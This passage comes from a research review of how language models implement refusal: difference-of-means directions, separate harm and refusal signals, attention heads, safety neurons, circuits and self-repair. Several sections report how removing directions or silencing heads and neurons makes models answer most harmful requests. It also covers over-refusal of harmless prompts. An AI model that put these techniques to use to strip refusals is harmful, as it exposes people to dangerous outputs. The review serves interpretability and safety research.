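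Their next experiment leaves less room for other explanations. They first showed that removing one direction can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. So they searched for "representationally independent" directions, meaning that removing either one leaves the other just as strong in every layer, and found several. Removing the first produced harmful answers roughly a third of the time, far more often than removing a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together produced harmful answers more often still, and removing four or more did so more often than removing the original difference of averages.

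The second condition for the direction account is that nothing else should affect whether a model refuses once the value along the direction is fixed. In Gemma 2 2B, refusals fell even though the original direction stayed about as strong as before, so that direction cannot be the only thing that affects refusal in this model. Both directions might still feed into some later variable that nobody has isolated.

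Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. This conclusion may be too strong, because they trained all their directions to produce the same target responses, which they had generated by steering with the original direction. They list the shared targets as a limitation.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model's representations of harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart, because models normally refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated them by studying the harmful requests a model accepted and the harmless ones it refused.

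One experiment compared activations at two token positions, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting tokens. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Harmless requests that the model mistakenly refused showed the reverse pattern. Activations therefore tracked harmfulness at the first position and whether the model would accept or refuse at the second.

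This gave Zhao and colleagues two directions, one for each position. They reported that the cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2 (identical directions have a cosine of 1, and directions at right angles have a cosine of 0). *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a similar 0.16 for GPT-OSS, and *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

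Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates cannot show what the directions represent. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

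This is evidence that the harmfulness direction meets Harding's third condition for representing harm, which is that changing the value can make a model mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. The refusal direction apparently does not meet it. The harmfulness direction also explains a kind of behaviour other than refusal, which was Hitchcock's reason for preferring one variable to another.

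A reader commenting on the online summary *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" is an answer, and that if the refusal direction really produced refusal, the model should have declined to answer the question at all. The reply partly agreed, saying that "refusal" describes what the direction usually does, and that it may work in a shallow way, by making words with a refusing sense more likely in the context. On that view, the 2024 experiment found a control for saying no, downstream of the model's judgement about harm.

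The representations upstream of refusal seem to depend more on the topic. The same summary reports that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* gives an example from Gemma-2-2b. The model normally helped when asked how to test the effect of a new bacterium in a laboratory. When the researchers amplified an earlier feature for infectious disease, it refused and mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen. They tried only three prompts, all written to be borderline cases for refusal, but found relevant features for each.

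### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, using 32 prompts to refuse and 32 harmless ones per category. Six categories concerned safety, policy or professional advice. The other five covered requests beyond the model's abilities, questions that treat the model as human, incomplete or unanswerable questions, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

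In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Directions for safety categories were more similar to each other than to the rest. Two directions that each combine the same shared part with a separate part of equal length have a cosine of 0.5, so these figures are consistent with a large common component.

Steering along these different directions had much the same effect. The test set contained 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. The results for Llama 3 8B include these:

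| Direction added | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 92% | 90% |
| Treats the model as human | 88% | 85% |
| Incomplete question | 65% | 70% |

All of the directions made the model refuse more prompts, harmful and harmless alike, and none helped it tell the two apart. Part of the similarity is a ceiling effect, since any two interventions that make a model refuse every prompt will look alike, whatever they do inside the model. But Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found the same trade-off, and most of the non-safety directions took effect more gradually.

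Removing the safety direction revealed more differences. Safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in four non-safety categories. The team then computed one direction from a mixture of all 11 categories. On a pooled test, removing this mixed direction eliminated 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. A single direction could therefore eliminate most refusals, although the paper's title denies that refusal is a single direction. Removing the safety direction alone eliminated only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8%. These low figures seem inconsistent with the collapse of safety refusals in the other test, so the contrast between the two directions deserves more weight than the exact numbers.

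For each category, Joad and colleagues selected the ten sparse autoencoder features that most clearly separated prompts the model had rightly refused from those it had rightly answered. A small set of features recurred across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few, such as features linked to legal disclaimers. When they rebuilt each direction from its refusal features, the result had an average cosine similarity of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the original. The 11 directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of a largely shared set of features.

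The shared core may be partly a result of reading the features only at the token just before the response. Differences in how the model reached that point could be undetectable there.

### Refusing from ignorance

Two 2026 studies compared safety refusals with refusals caused by not knowing the answer, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son and colleagues) used 213 sets of four matched questions. A set might contain a request for the phone number of someone who does not exist, a similar request about a real person, and a harmless counterpart of each. In six models, the peak cosine similarity between the directions for the two kinds of refusal was 0.70 to 0.79.

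Son and colleagues also report that the direction midway between the two has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.95 with each. This adds no evidence, because the cosine between the two directions already determines that value. Even if they were at right angles, it would be 0.71.

A better guide is how well a probe for one kind of refusal detects the other. Probes trained on safety refusals separated knowledge refusals from their counterparts with 80% to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Signals specific to each kind became prominent only in the last layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

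Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found almost no overlap between the direction for safety refusals and the direction for admitting ignorance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between them averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. Removing the safety direction from that model cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while admissions of ignorance rose from 82% to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. The cosines were also low in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

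The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues matched their questions so closely that a request for a fictional person's phone number still resembles a request for private data. A model might refuse it partly on privacy grounds, which would make the two directions overlap. Matching removes differences of topic and wording, but it can also make the two kinds of refusal more alike than they usually are.

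Aaliyan's removal test suggests that ordinary ignorance refusals in Llama-3.1-8B do not need the safety direction. It is more informative on this question than the experiments by Son and colleagues, who added directions instead. Adding them generally raised refusal rates on both kinds of harmless question, though much less in Gemma than in Llama. Both results can hold if the safety direction can cause either kind of refusal but only safety refusals depend on it.

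### Refusing on instruction

A model can also refuse because it was instructed to. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared safety refusals with those of a model instructed to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control, beyond which adding more brings little improvement.

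Removing one direction was enough to stop safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and directions found by different methods worked about equally well. Removing even five directions was not enough to stop refusals in general. It did little in Llama and made Qwen's responses incoherent. Removing the safety directions also did little to stop instructed refusals.

The comparison is not quite fair, however, because Wang and colleagues computed the safety directions at the end of a request, before the model had responded, but the general directions at the end of a finished response. By then the activity may reflect what the model has just written more than the decision to refuse. The failure could therefore be due to the choice of directions rather than a more complicated mechanism.

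The number of directions needed to steer a behaviour also differs from the number that must stay fixed for other details to have no effect on it. One direction can be enough to control a behaviour that several directions influence, just as one brake can stop a bicycle that has two.

### How a refusal is worded

Joad and colleagues noticed that their directions differed most in the style of refusal they produced. The direction from questions that treat the model as human made it remind the user that it is not human, while the direction from incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion.

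Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked Gemma-2-9B ten questions about its own instructions that it already declined to answer, such as "What is your system prompt?" When they added the direction for harmful content to the model's activations, it still mostly refused, but it now talked about harm and illegal activity. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 when they added random directions of the same size.

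The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model itself to harmful requests raised phrases like "as a language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova suggest that the harm direction carries information about wording that the self-question direction mostly lacks. The samples are small, and their list of safety phrases includes stock openings such as "I cannot provide", so part of the change is one stock phrase replacing another.

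The wording of a refusal is also weak evidence about why a model refuses. A commenter on *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* pointed out that models seem to decide first and write the justification afterwards, which is why a steered model can end up warning about yoga. A direction that changes the stated reason may therefore have no effect on the decision to refuse.

### One control without one mechanism

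Adding any one of many different directions has much the same effect on refusal, yet removing them one at a time suggests that refusal has several parts. These results seem to conflict partly because adding a direction and removing it test different things.

Steering along one direction also changes the activation's value along any direction that overlaps with it. If later layers respond to some direction v, adding enough of any direction with a positive cosine to v can cause refusal. Many directions can meet this condition. For example, five directions at right angles to each other can each have a cosine of about 0.45 with v. Finding many directions that induce refusal shows that their effects converge somewhere, but not that the model uses each of them when it refuses without steering.

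Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found direct evidence of such convergence. They obtained refusal directions in three ways, one by subtracting averages and two by training, and the cosines between the resulting directions were only 0.10 to 0.42. They also traced which connections between a network's components carried the effect of steering. In three models, roughly a tenth of the connections after the point of steering were enough to recover 85% of that effect.

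In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the sets of connections for the three kinds of direction overlapped by about 90%. A set found with one direction also worked for the others, whereas random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. This explains how different directions can control refusal in the same way. It is weaker evidence about ordinary refusals, because the experiment traced the effects of artificially pushing the activations, and it applied all the directions at the same layer.

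Removing a direction is the better test of what ordinary refusals depend on, and it shows that they depend on more than one thing. Models still refuse for lack of knowledge after the safety direction is removed, and the representationally independent directions affect refusal even when the original direction keeps its strength.

A defender of the direction account could reply that much of the variety comes from how the directions are measured. The difference between the average activations on hate speech and on requests for legal advice reflects both topic and anything related to refusal. Each category's direction could therefore be the same refusal signal mixed with some information about topic. This would explain the cosines near 0.5, the shared features and the success of the mixed direction. It also fits the results on style, since the leftover topic information would affect the content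 of a refusal.

The reply works fairly well for the safety categories. It does not explain Aaliyan's result, in which removing a direction nearly abolished one kind of refusal while the other persisted. It also does not show that a direction is a whole mechanism, because Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm is a separate, earlier step.

So a single direction can control refusal even if more than one mechanism produces it. Most likely, topic-specific signs of harm feed a common signal for safety refusals, and other kinds of refusal join the same pathway later or only where the model produces the words. The way researchers score the experiments makes these mechanisms look more unified than they are, because if the only possible outcomes are refusing and complying, every intervention can only register as more or less refusal.

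These results come from a limited set of models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters. In some other models, no intervention on a single direction removes refusal. The experiments also do not establish which attention heads write the common signal.

### How good a control the direction is

Removing the direction reduces refusal with little effect on most other abilities tested. In the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues tested, removing it changed scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics by at most 1.5 percentage points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

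Optimising the choice of direction reduces this damage. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-of-averages direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the direction optimised by Wollschläger and colleagues lowered it to 56.7. Across models, their method made the drop in score about 40% smaller.

The direction is a much cruder tool for making a model safer. When Joad and colleagues used it this way, it led to nearly as many refusals of harmless prompts as of harmful ones. The optimised direction still involved a trade-off, but at any given rate of refusing harmless prompts, it led models to refuse a somewhat larger share of harmful ones than the difference of averages did.

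Steering models toward other kinds of refusal has similar side effects. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes steering models to decline questions when an image lacks the information needed to answer them. Steering increased refusals on those grounds under most conditions, but it also increased generic refusals and led the models to answer some questions they had previously declined. The study found no sign of blanket refusal, though its checks could not rule out worse performance on other answerable questions.

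Models represent harm and refusal separately, which suggests why the refusal direction is a poor tool for correcting mistakes. When a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, weakening refusal gets the user an answer, but it also makes the model more willing to help someone build a pipe bomb. Correcting the mistaken refusal without this side effect requires a change earlier in the network, where the model still represents the two requests differently.

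## Experiments on attention heads, neurons and feature circuits

Some attention heads and neurons must write the refusal direction into the residual stream, and others must use it to produce the words of a refusal. Researchers look for these components to learn how a model gets from a harmful request to a refusal. They have found several small sets whose removal ends most refusals. But different methods yield different sets, and it is hard to tell which of them, if any, is the mechanism.

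### Scoring heads one at a time

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, scored each head by removing it and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed on a harmful request:

score(h) = D(p ‖ p without h)

Here p is the probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ. The score does not distinguish changes toward refusal from changes away from it. Suppose a model opens with "I cannot" 90% of the time and with "Sorry" 10% of the time. If removing a head makes the two equally likely, the score is about 0.37, although the model refuses as often as before. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that a safety-trained model nearly always refuses such requests, so most changes should be away from refusal.

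Llama-2-7b-chat answered 4% of harmful requests when intact and 64% when the top-scoring head for each request was removed. In Vicuna-7b, a related model, the share rose from 27% to 55%. To find heads that matter for harmful requests in general, the team used a second score, which measures how far removing heads rotates the main directions of the model's final activations across a whole set of requests. They then built up a group of heads by greedy search on this score. With three of its 1,024 heads removed, Llama-2 answered about 72% of harmful requests. Removing more lowered the figure because the model began to write nonsense.

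These results depend heavily on how a head is removed. One method forced a head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, and the other shrank its output almost to nothing. With heads chosen for a whole set of requests, the first method raised the share of harmful answers by 63 to 68 percentage points on average, and the second by 0 to 2. The two methods' top-ten lists of heads hardly overlapped.

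Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by extracting information from the request, and suggest that redundant parts can make up for a silenced head. But forcing a head to attend equally to everything makes it write an average of the whole prompt instead of silencing it. The head may never do this in ordinary operation, and the resulting signal could disrupt refusal by itself. The matching condition of Craver and colleagues is meant to catch this problem. The near-zero effect of silencing is better evidence about whether refusal depends on those heads, and it suggests that it doesn't.

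### Searching for a whole circuit

Scoring heads separately can miss components that matter only in combination. *SafeSeek* instead gives every head and neuron an on/off switch and trains all the switches together. The goal is to find a small network that still refuses, leaving a large remainder that keeps the model's general abilities but no longer refuses.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the remainder lacked 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. It gave harmful answers to 96.9% of harmful test requests, compared with 0.8% for the full model, and to 81.5% on a different benchmark. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 69.7 to 64.2. The small network kept 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and gave no harmful answers.

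*SafeSeek* presents this last result as evidence that the small circuit is sufficient for safety. The experiment resembles the strong test of sufficiency, in which a part has to work with everything else switched off. However, a network missing almost all its components might give no harmful answers because it refuses everything or because it can't write a coherent answer to anything, and counting harmful answers does not distinguish these cases.

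The search also gave different circuits depending on which units it could use:

| Units available to the search | Share removed | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Heads only | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% |
| Neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% |

The refusal signal most likely passes through both neurons and attention heads, and the search can interrupt it at either. If removing a component stops refusal, that doesn't make the component the whole mechanism. A researcher who saw only the second row might conclude that refusal depends on neurons, and one who saw only the third might conclude that heads are essential.

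The search method also affects how cleanly refusal can be separated from other abilities. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports removing refusal while preserving other abilities by changing only 1–2% of a model's parameters, whereas the standard methods it tested changed more than 27%. Another attribution method, applied to the same objective, damaged the models' other abilities.

### Safety neurons

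Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compared each neuron's average activity on harmful and harmless prompts and selected the 0.1% that differed most. The 2024 team had used the same difference of averages to find a direction instead of individual neurons. Herring and colleagues silenced the selected neurons in eight Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Refusals of 100 harmful prompts fell by more than half in six of the eight models. In Qwen2.5-7B they fell from 87% to 2%, but in Qwen2.5-3B only from 90% to 58%.

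The content of the responses seems to have changed less. Herring and colleagues detected refusals by looking for keywords. When another language model rated the content of the responses, the scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. Many responses that no longer looked like refusals probably contained little of the requested content.

The exact figures also need some caution. The paper's first experiment gives a refusal rate of 90% for the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B, but the second gives 43.4%. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to using fewer prompts to select the neurons, but that can't change the refusal rate of an unmodified model.

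Silencing the neurons left general-knowledge scores within a point of normal, while full-strength steering along an average difference made most of the models repetitive or incoherent. This favours silencing neurons over strong steering, but not over removing a direction, which also did little damage to most abilities in the 2024 experiments.

The same procedure found neurons that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in base models. Silencing those neurons changed what the models wrote about but had no consistent effect on refusal, which was mostly rare to begin with. The chat and base versions of Llama-3.2-1B shared only 17 of their top 200 neurons, and those of Qwen2.5-3B shared 28. In both versions, most of these neurons were in the last layers, but so were the neurons the procedure picked out for naming capital cities and for grammar. Their position is therefore weak evidence about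 refusal in particular.

The quality of a list of neurons depends on the score used to select them. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven such scores in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They scored rows of weight matrices, each of which computes one number in a component's output. For each score, they deleted the 30% of rows ranked least important and measured how well the model still predicted text. If the score is good, deleting those rows should do little harm to the model's predictions.

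A highly reproducible ranking can still be wrong. One score, based on average activity, gave almost the same ranking from 8 text samples as from 128, with a correlation of 0.994. But deleting the rows it ranked as unimportant raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity, which increases as the model's predictions get worse, to about 140,000. The perplexity was only 98 and 830 for two attribution methods whose rankings were less stable.

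Eswar and colleagues then looked for rows whose deletion makes a model refuse more requests about hate and crime. Both attribution methods found such rows, and deleting random rows from the same layers did not increase these refusals. But the two methods found few of the same rows. The team therefore treats each set as one of many that would work, and does not claim to have found a unique mechanism. Since deleting these rows increases refusal, they presumably suppress it normally, so they may not be the parts that produce it.

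### From detecting harm to refusing

A list of parts also leaves out how the parts work together. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, propose a sequence of three groups, which they looked for in six chat models:

- **Harm-detecting heads** attend to the word that makes a request harmful. The team compared prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", and scored each head by how much more attention it paid to that word in the harmful version.
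- **Safety neurons** write along a refusal direction while the model produces its response.
- **Refusal heads** also write along that direction during the response.

The refusal direction defines two of the three groups, so this circuit is mostly a proposal about which components write the direction and what activates them, rather than an alternative to the direction account.

To test the sequence, Chu and colleagues swapped only the detecting heads' output between harmful and harmless runs and measured how strongly the refusal heads then wrote along the direction. In five of the six models, putting the harmless output into a harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the usual gap between the two runs. The reverse swap closed 39% to 71%. Everything before the detecting heads stayed the same, so a shared earlier cause cannot explain the change. This is good evidence that the detecting heads influence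 the refusal heads. However, much of the gap remained, and the test did not measure the model's response.

Llama 3 was the exception, with figures of only 0.7% and 18.2%. But when the team removed the top 1% of the circuit's components and tested the models on harmful requests designed to get past refusal, Llama 3's share of safe responses fell the most, from 75% to 2%. The components evidently matter in Llama 3, but the proposed order may be wrong for it. Its refusal heads may get most of their signal from somewhere other than the detecting heads.

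The refusal heads seem to respond to harm and not just to unusual or difficult input. In Qwen3-4B, their average signal was 0.98 on harmful requests, 0.36 on harmless requests that sound alarming, and −0.05 on mathematics problems. The contrast was weaker in Llama 2, where the corresponding values were 0.24, 0.15 and 0.12.

Chu and colleagues also repeated their selection on random samples containing 80% of their 51 prompt pairs. The sets of refusal heads overlapped by 79% to 97%, and the sets of safety neurons by 72% to 91%. This shows that a few odd prompts did not determine the result. But any two samples share most of their prompts, so the test doesn't show whether they would have selected the same heads using a different kind of harmful request.

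Attribution graphs give a more detailed picture of a single refusal. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed them to trace the features that lead a model to produce a particular token. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers traced the model's refusal of a request that spelled out "bomb" letter by letter. Features for the letters combined to represent the word and activated features for bombs and weapons. These then activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which made "I", the first word of the refusal, more likely.

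This is the same general order that Chu and colleagues propose, with more detail about what the model represents at each step. But the graph covers only one request and one word of the response. It also consists of features, so it doesn't identify the heads that researchers would need to find for the head-circuit account.

### A gate and its amplifiers

Frank most directly tests whether later heads depend on an earlier one. He studied Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B in depth and screened nine more models from six labs for candidate heads. Each main analysis used 120 pairs of prompts. The political set, for example, pairs a question about what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 with the same question about the Berlin Wall. A second set pairs harmful requests with harmless ones.

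The Qwen results come from the political set, so they concern censorship more than safety, and they may not concern refusal much. An automated count found that Qwen3-8B refused only 9 of the 120 sensitive questions, 8 of them about Tiananmen Square. Most of the other answers were factual, evasive or slanted. In a related test, the automated count again found 9 refusals, but two human raters counted 22 and 44. For most of the sensitive questions, the circuit must therefore be doing something other than making the model refuse.

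Frank's main measure does not depend on whether the model refuses. The model first writes a short answer to the control question. He then measures how improbable that same answer is after each of the two questions. If ℓ(s) is its improbability after the sensitive question and ℓ(c) after the control question, the gap is G = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c). For a head h,

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with h from c)] ÷ G
sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with h from s) − ℓ(c)] ÷ G

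Suppose ℓ(s) is 3 and ℓ(c) is 1, so the gap is 2. If copying the head's activity from the control run into the sensitive run lowers ℓ(s) to 2.9, the head's necessity is 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5%.

In Qwen3-8B, the gate head had a necessity of 1.13% and a sufficiency of 0.34%. The figures were 3.37% and 3.31% for Phi-4-mini's gate, and 8.45% and 1.34% for Gemma-2-2B's. The Qwen effect is very small but not a fluke, since none of 10,000 random reversals of sign in the data produced a joint effect as large.

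The measure also confounds policy with topic. Any model, censored or not, assigns a low probability to an answer about the Berlin Wall after a question about Tiananmen Square, because the answer is off topic. Part of the gap therefore has nothing to do with policy, and a head that only carries information about the topic could score well.

Next, Frank silenced each gate and measured how much later heads contributed to refusal words. The contribution fell in most of the later heads he tested in Qwen, in three of five in Phi and in two of three in Gemma. In a smaller check on 20 prompt pairs, silencing Qwen's gate reduced the later contributions by an average of 10.5%. Silencing each of ten random heads at similar depths reduced them by 3.9% on average and by 7.7% at most. The gate matters more than a typical head, but about nine-tenths of the later signal remains without it, so the word "gate"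 overstates the head's control.

Human ratings confirm that Phi-4-mini still refuses without its gate, in 32 of 33 cases compared with 33 of 33 for the unmodified model. Removing a group of five or seven heads in one layer left 30 refusals. Removing ten heads spread across several layers left only 8, while removing an older selection of 26 heads left 14. The choice of heads evidently mattered more than their number. In Gemma, even the largest intervention only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29.

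The best behavioural evidence for a single head comes from requests written in a letter-substitution cipher. Phi-4-mini tended to treat these as puzzles to decode and refused none of them, and its gate had almost no measurable effect. When Frank replaced the gate's activity with its activity on the ordinary version of each request, an automated count found refusals in 58 of 120 cases. The same procedure in Qwen produced no refusals, even with ten heads. So Phi's gate can cause refusal, although Phi can still refuse without it, as with the six Llama-2 heads in the 2023 project.

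### Why the measurements rank heads differently

Frank's methods disagree about how important Qwen's gate is:

| Method | What it measures | Result for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | How far a head's own output favours refusal words | 292nd of 1,152 heads |
| Directional intervention | The effect of weakening the sensitive-topic signal inside a head | 6th |
| Interchange | The effect of swapping a head's whole activity between prompts | 1st of the 10 heads tested |
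| Knockout | How much later heads depend on the head | 5 of 6 later heads weakened |

Direct attribution misses what a head does through other heads. Suppose head A writes 1 unit towards refusal, and head B responds to it by writing 10 more. Direct attribution assigns 1 unit to A and 10 to B, but removing A removes all 11. So a head can directly contribute under 1% of the output signal and still influence the heads that contribute more.

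The other two methods also have limitations. Directional intervention affects only the part of a head's activity along one chosen direction, so it misses whatever else the head carries. Interchange uses realistic values, but Frank ran it only on the ten heads that did best under directional intervention, so a stronger gate could be among the other 1,142. The two methods picked the same top head in only four of the 12 models.

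None of these rankings covers the MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs supplied about 23% of the direct signal on varied political questions and about 61% on questions about a single topic, so a complete account of Qwen's circuit would have to include them. Searches that can select neurons suggest the same for other models.

These differences aren't contradictions, because researchers use the methods to answer different questions. Disagreement is more troubling between methods meant to answer the same question, such as the two ways of removing a head that Zhou and colleagues compared. In that case, which heads a researcher reports as "the safety heads" depends partly on the choice of method.

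### More prompts, larger models

The number of prompts and the screening method can also change which heads are identified. Frank's top candidate in Llama-3.2-3B was near the middle of the network with 16 prompt pairs, but in the last layer with 120. In Llama-3.3-70B, two screening methods selected candidate heads 51 layers apart. The Qwen3-8B findings were more stable. The gate and the three main amplifiers kept their places as the prompt set grew from 24 pairs to 120, though about half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th changed.

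Single heads also tend to matter less in larger models. The table shows how much weakening the most influential head reduced the improbability of the ordinary answer, in natural-log units per token:

| Model family | Parameters | Smaller model | Larger model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8B and 32B | 0.137 | 0.105 | 1.3-fold |
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 9B | 1.015 | 0.129 | 8-fold |
| Phi-4 | 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 | 0.083 | 17-fold |
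| Qwen2.5 | 7B and 72B | 0.906 | 0.016 | 57-fold |

The obvious explanation is that larger models have more heads and spread refusal across them, but the method might also suit small models better. Interchange effects shrank much less in three of the families, and in Qwen3 they grew from 1.1% to 3.2% of the gap. So the evidence for the first explanation is suggestive at best, and no one has yet run the full gate-and-amplifier analysis on a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

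Refusal behavior and the contribution of individual heads to it can also change between generations of a model. On 24 political questions, the refusal rate rose from 4% in Qwen2.5 to 33% in Qwen3, then fell to 0% in Qwen3.5. The top head's direct contribution to refusal also peaked in Qwen3 and fell sharply in Qwen3.5. A developer who had built a monitor around that head would have had to build a new one.

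### Prediction and intervention

Knowing a circuit would help with prediction if its activity showed which requests a model will refuse, but the existing evidence is not encouraging. Frank compared 96 human-scored responses from Phi-4-mini with the change each intervention made to a sensitivity signal in the residual stream. The correlation with refusal was 0.43 across all interventions but −0.09 within each intervention, which is indistinguishable from zero. The signal could be used to tell which interventions were strong, but not which requests would stop producing refusals. This was a weak test because some interventions changed almost no responses, but a developer would need a positive result before relying on the signal.

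Components have been more useful for changing refusal when researchers change many of them together. Chu and colleagues strengthened the detecting and refusal heads, along with the safety neurons in some models. On harmful requests optimised to get past refusal, the average share of safe responses rose from about 43% to 70%. Scores on four general tests fell by about 2 points on average. The average refusal rate for harmless requests that sound alarming rose from 34% to 41%, though in Llama 2 it fell from 69% to 64%.

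That looks like a better trade-off than Joad and colleagues got by steering along a direction, which raised refusals of harmless prompts nearly as much as refusals of harmful ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompts, but it fits the idea that mistaken refusals are easier to avoid upstream of the refusal direction. However, the method works only within a narrow range. With larger groups of heads and stronger amplification, Llama 3's share of safe responses fell from 99% to almost nothing.

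For a developer, the practical unit at this level is a group of components spread over several layers. A single head has too little effect, and its rank depends too much on the prompts and the method. The developer also has to find the group again for each model and test it on complete responses, because Gemma still refused almost every time even though its heads depended on one another as the circuit predicted.

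## Experiments that remove one part and find refusal intact

Phi-4-mini still refuses almost every harmful request after its gate head is removed, and so does Gemma-2-2B after whole groups of heads are removed. On the distributed account, many parts produce refusal and none is necessary, so refusal should survive these removals. But refusal would also survive the removal of a part that had nothing to do with it. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how a network can still refuse after losing a part that contributed to refusal.

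### Backups and counterweights

Refusal may survive the removal of one part because of self-repair, in which later parts make up for the removed one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case of self-repair in GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to predict "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Removing them lowered that preference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads nearly tripled their contribution. Removing all eleven did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

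Tests of one part at a time therefore underestimate both groups. The main heads look unimportant because others cover for them, and the backups look unimportant because they do little until the main heads are gone. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in an intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. They propose comparing two removals:

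growth(u) = (effect of removing u once the main parts are gone) − (effect of removing u while they are in place)

In the example of two smoke detectors on one siren, growth is large for each detector and zero for an unconnected one. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by growth identified the eight known backup heads much better than standard importance scores from the intact model, though a score based on which heads are active together did nearly as well.

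Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that a backup switches on when a part is removed. They think the apparent backup is usually a counterweight that was already opposing that part. Suppose a head adds 10 units towards refusal, and a later neuron subtracts 0.4 for each unit the head adds, so together they contribute 6. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10, which can look as if a backup had supplied the other 4.

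To test this, they weakened a signal by degrees in four models that were judging statements true or false. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal falls far enough, and then jump. A counterweight should respond in proportion:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is a later part's contribution to the verdict, and λ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false. "Own" is what the part contributes regardless of the signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later parts, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths fairly well.

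Neither study concerns refusal, but both explain why removing one part can give misleading results. They disagree about whether the intact model has a backup for the removed part. If it does, the backup is part of the mechanism. If it has only components that counteract that part, the model is less robust than the removal experiments suggest.

### A circuit search in Gemma 2B

In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan looked for a refusal circuit and mostly failed to find one. The study was an application to MATS, a research training programme, and used an older model than Gemma-2-2B. Its main data were three pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair differed by one word, such as asking how to assemble a bomb and how to assemble a table.

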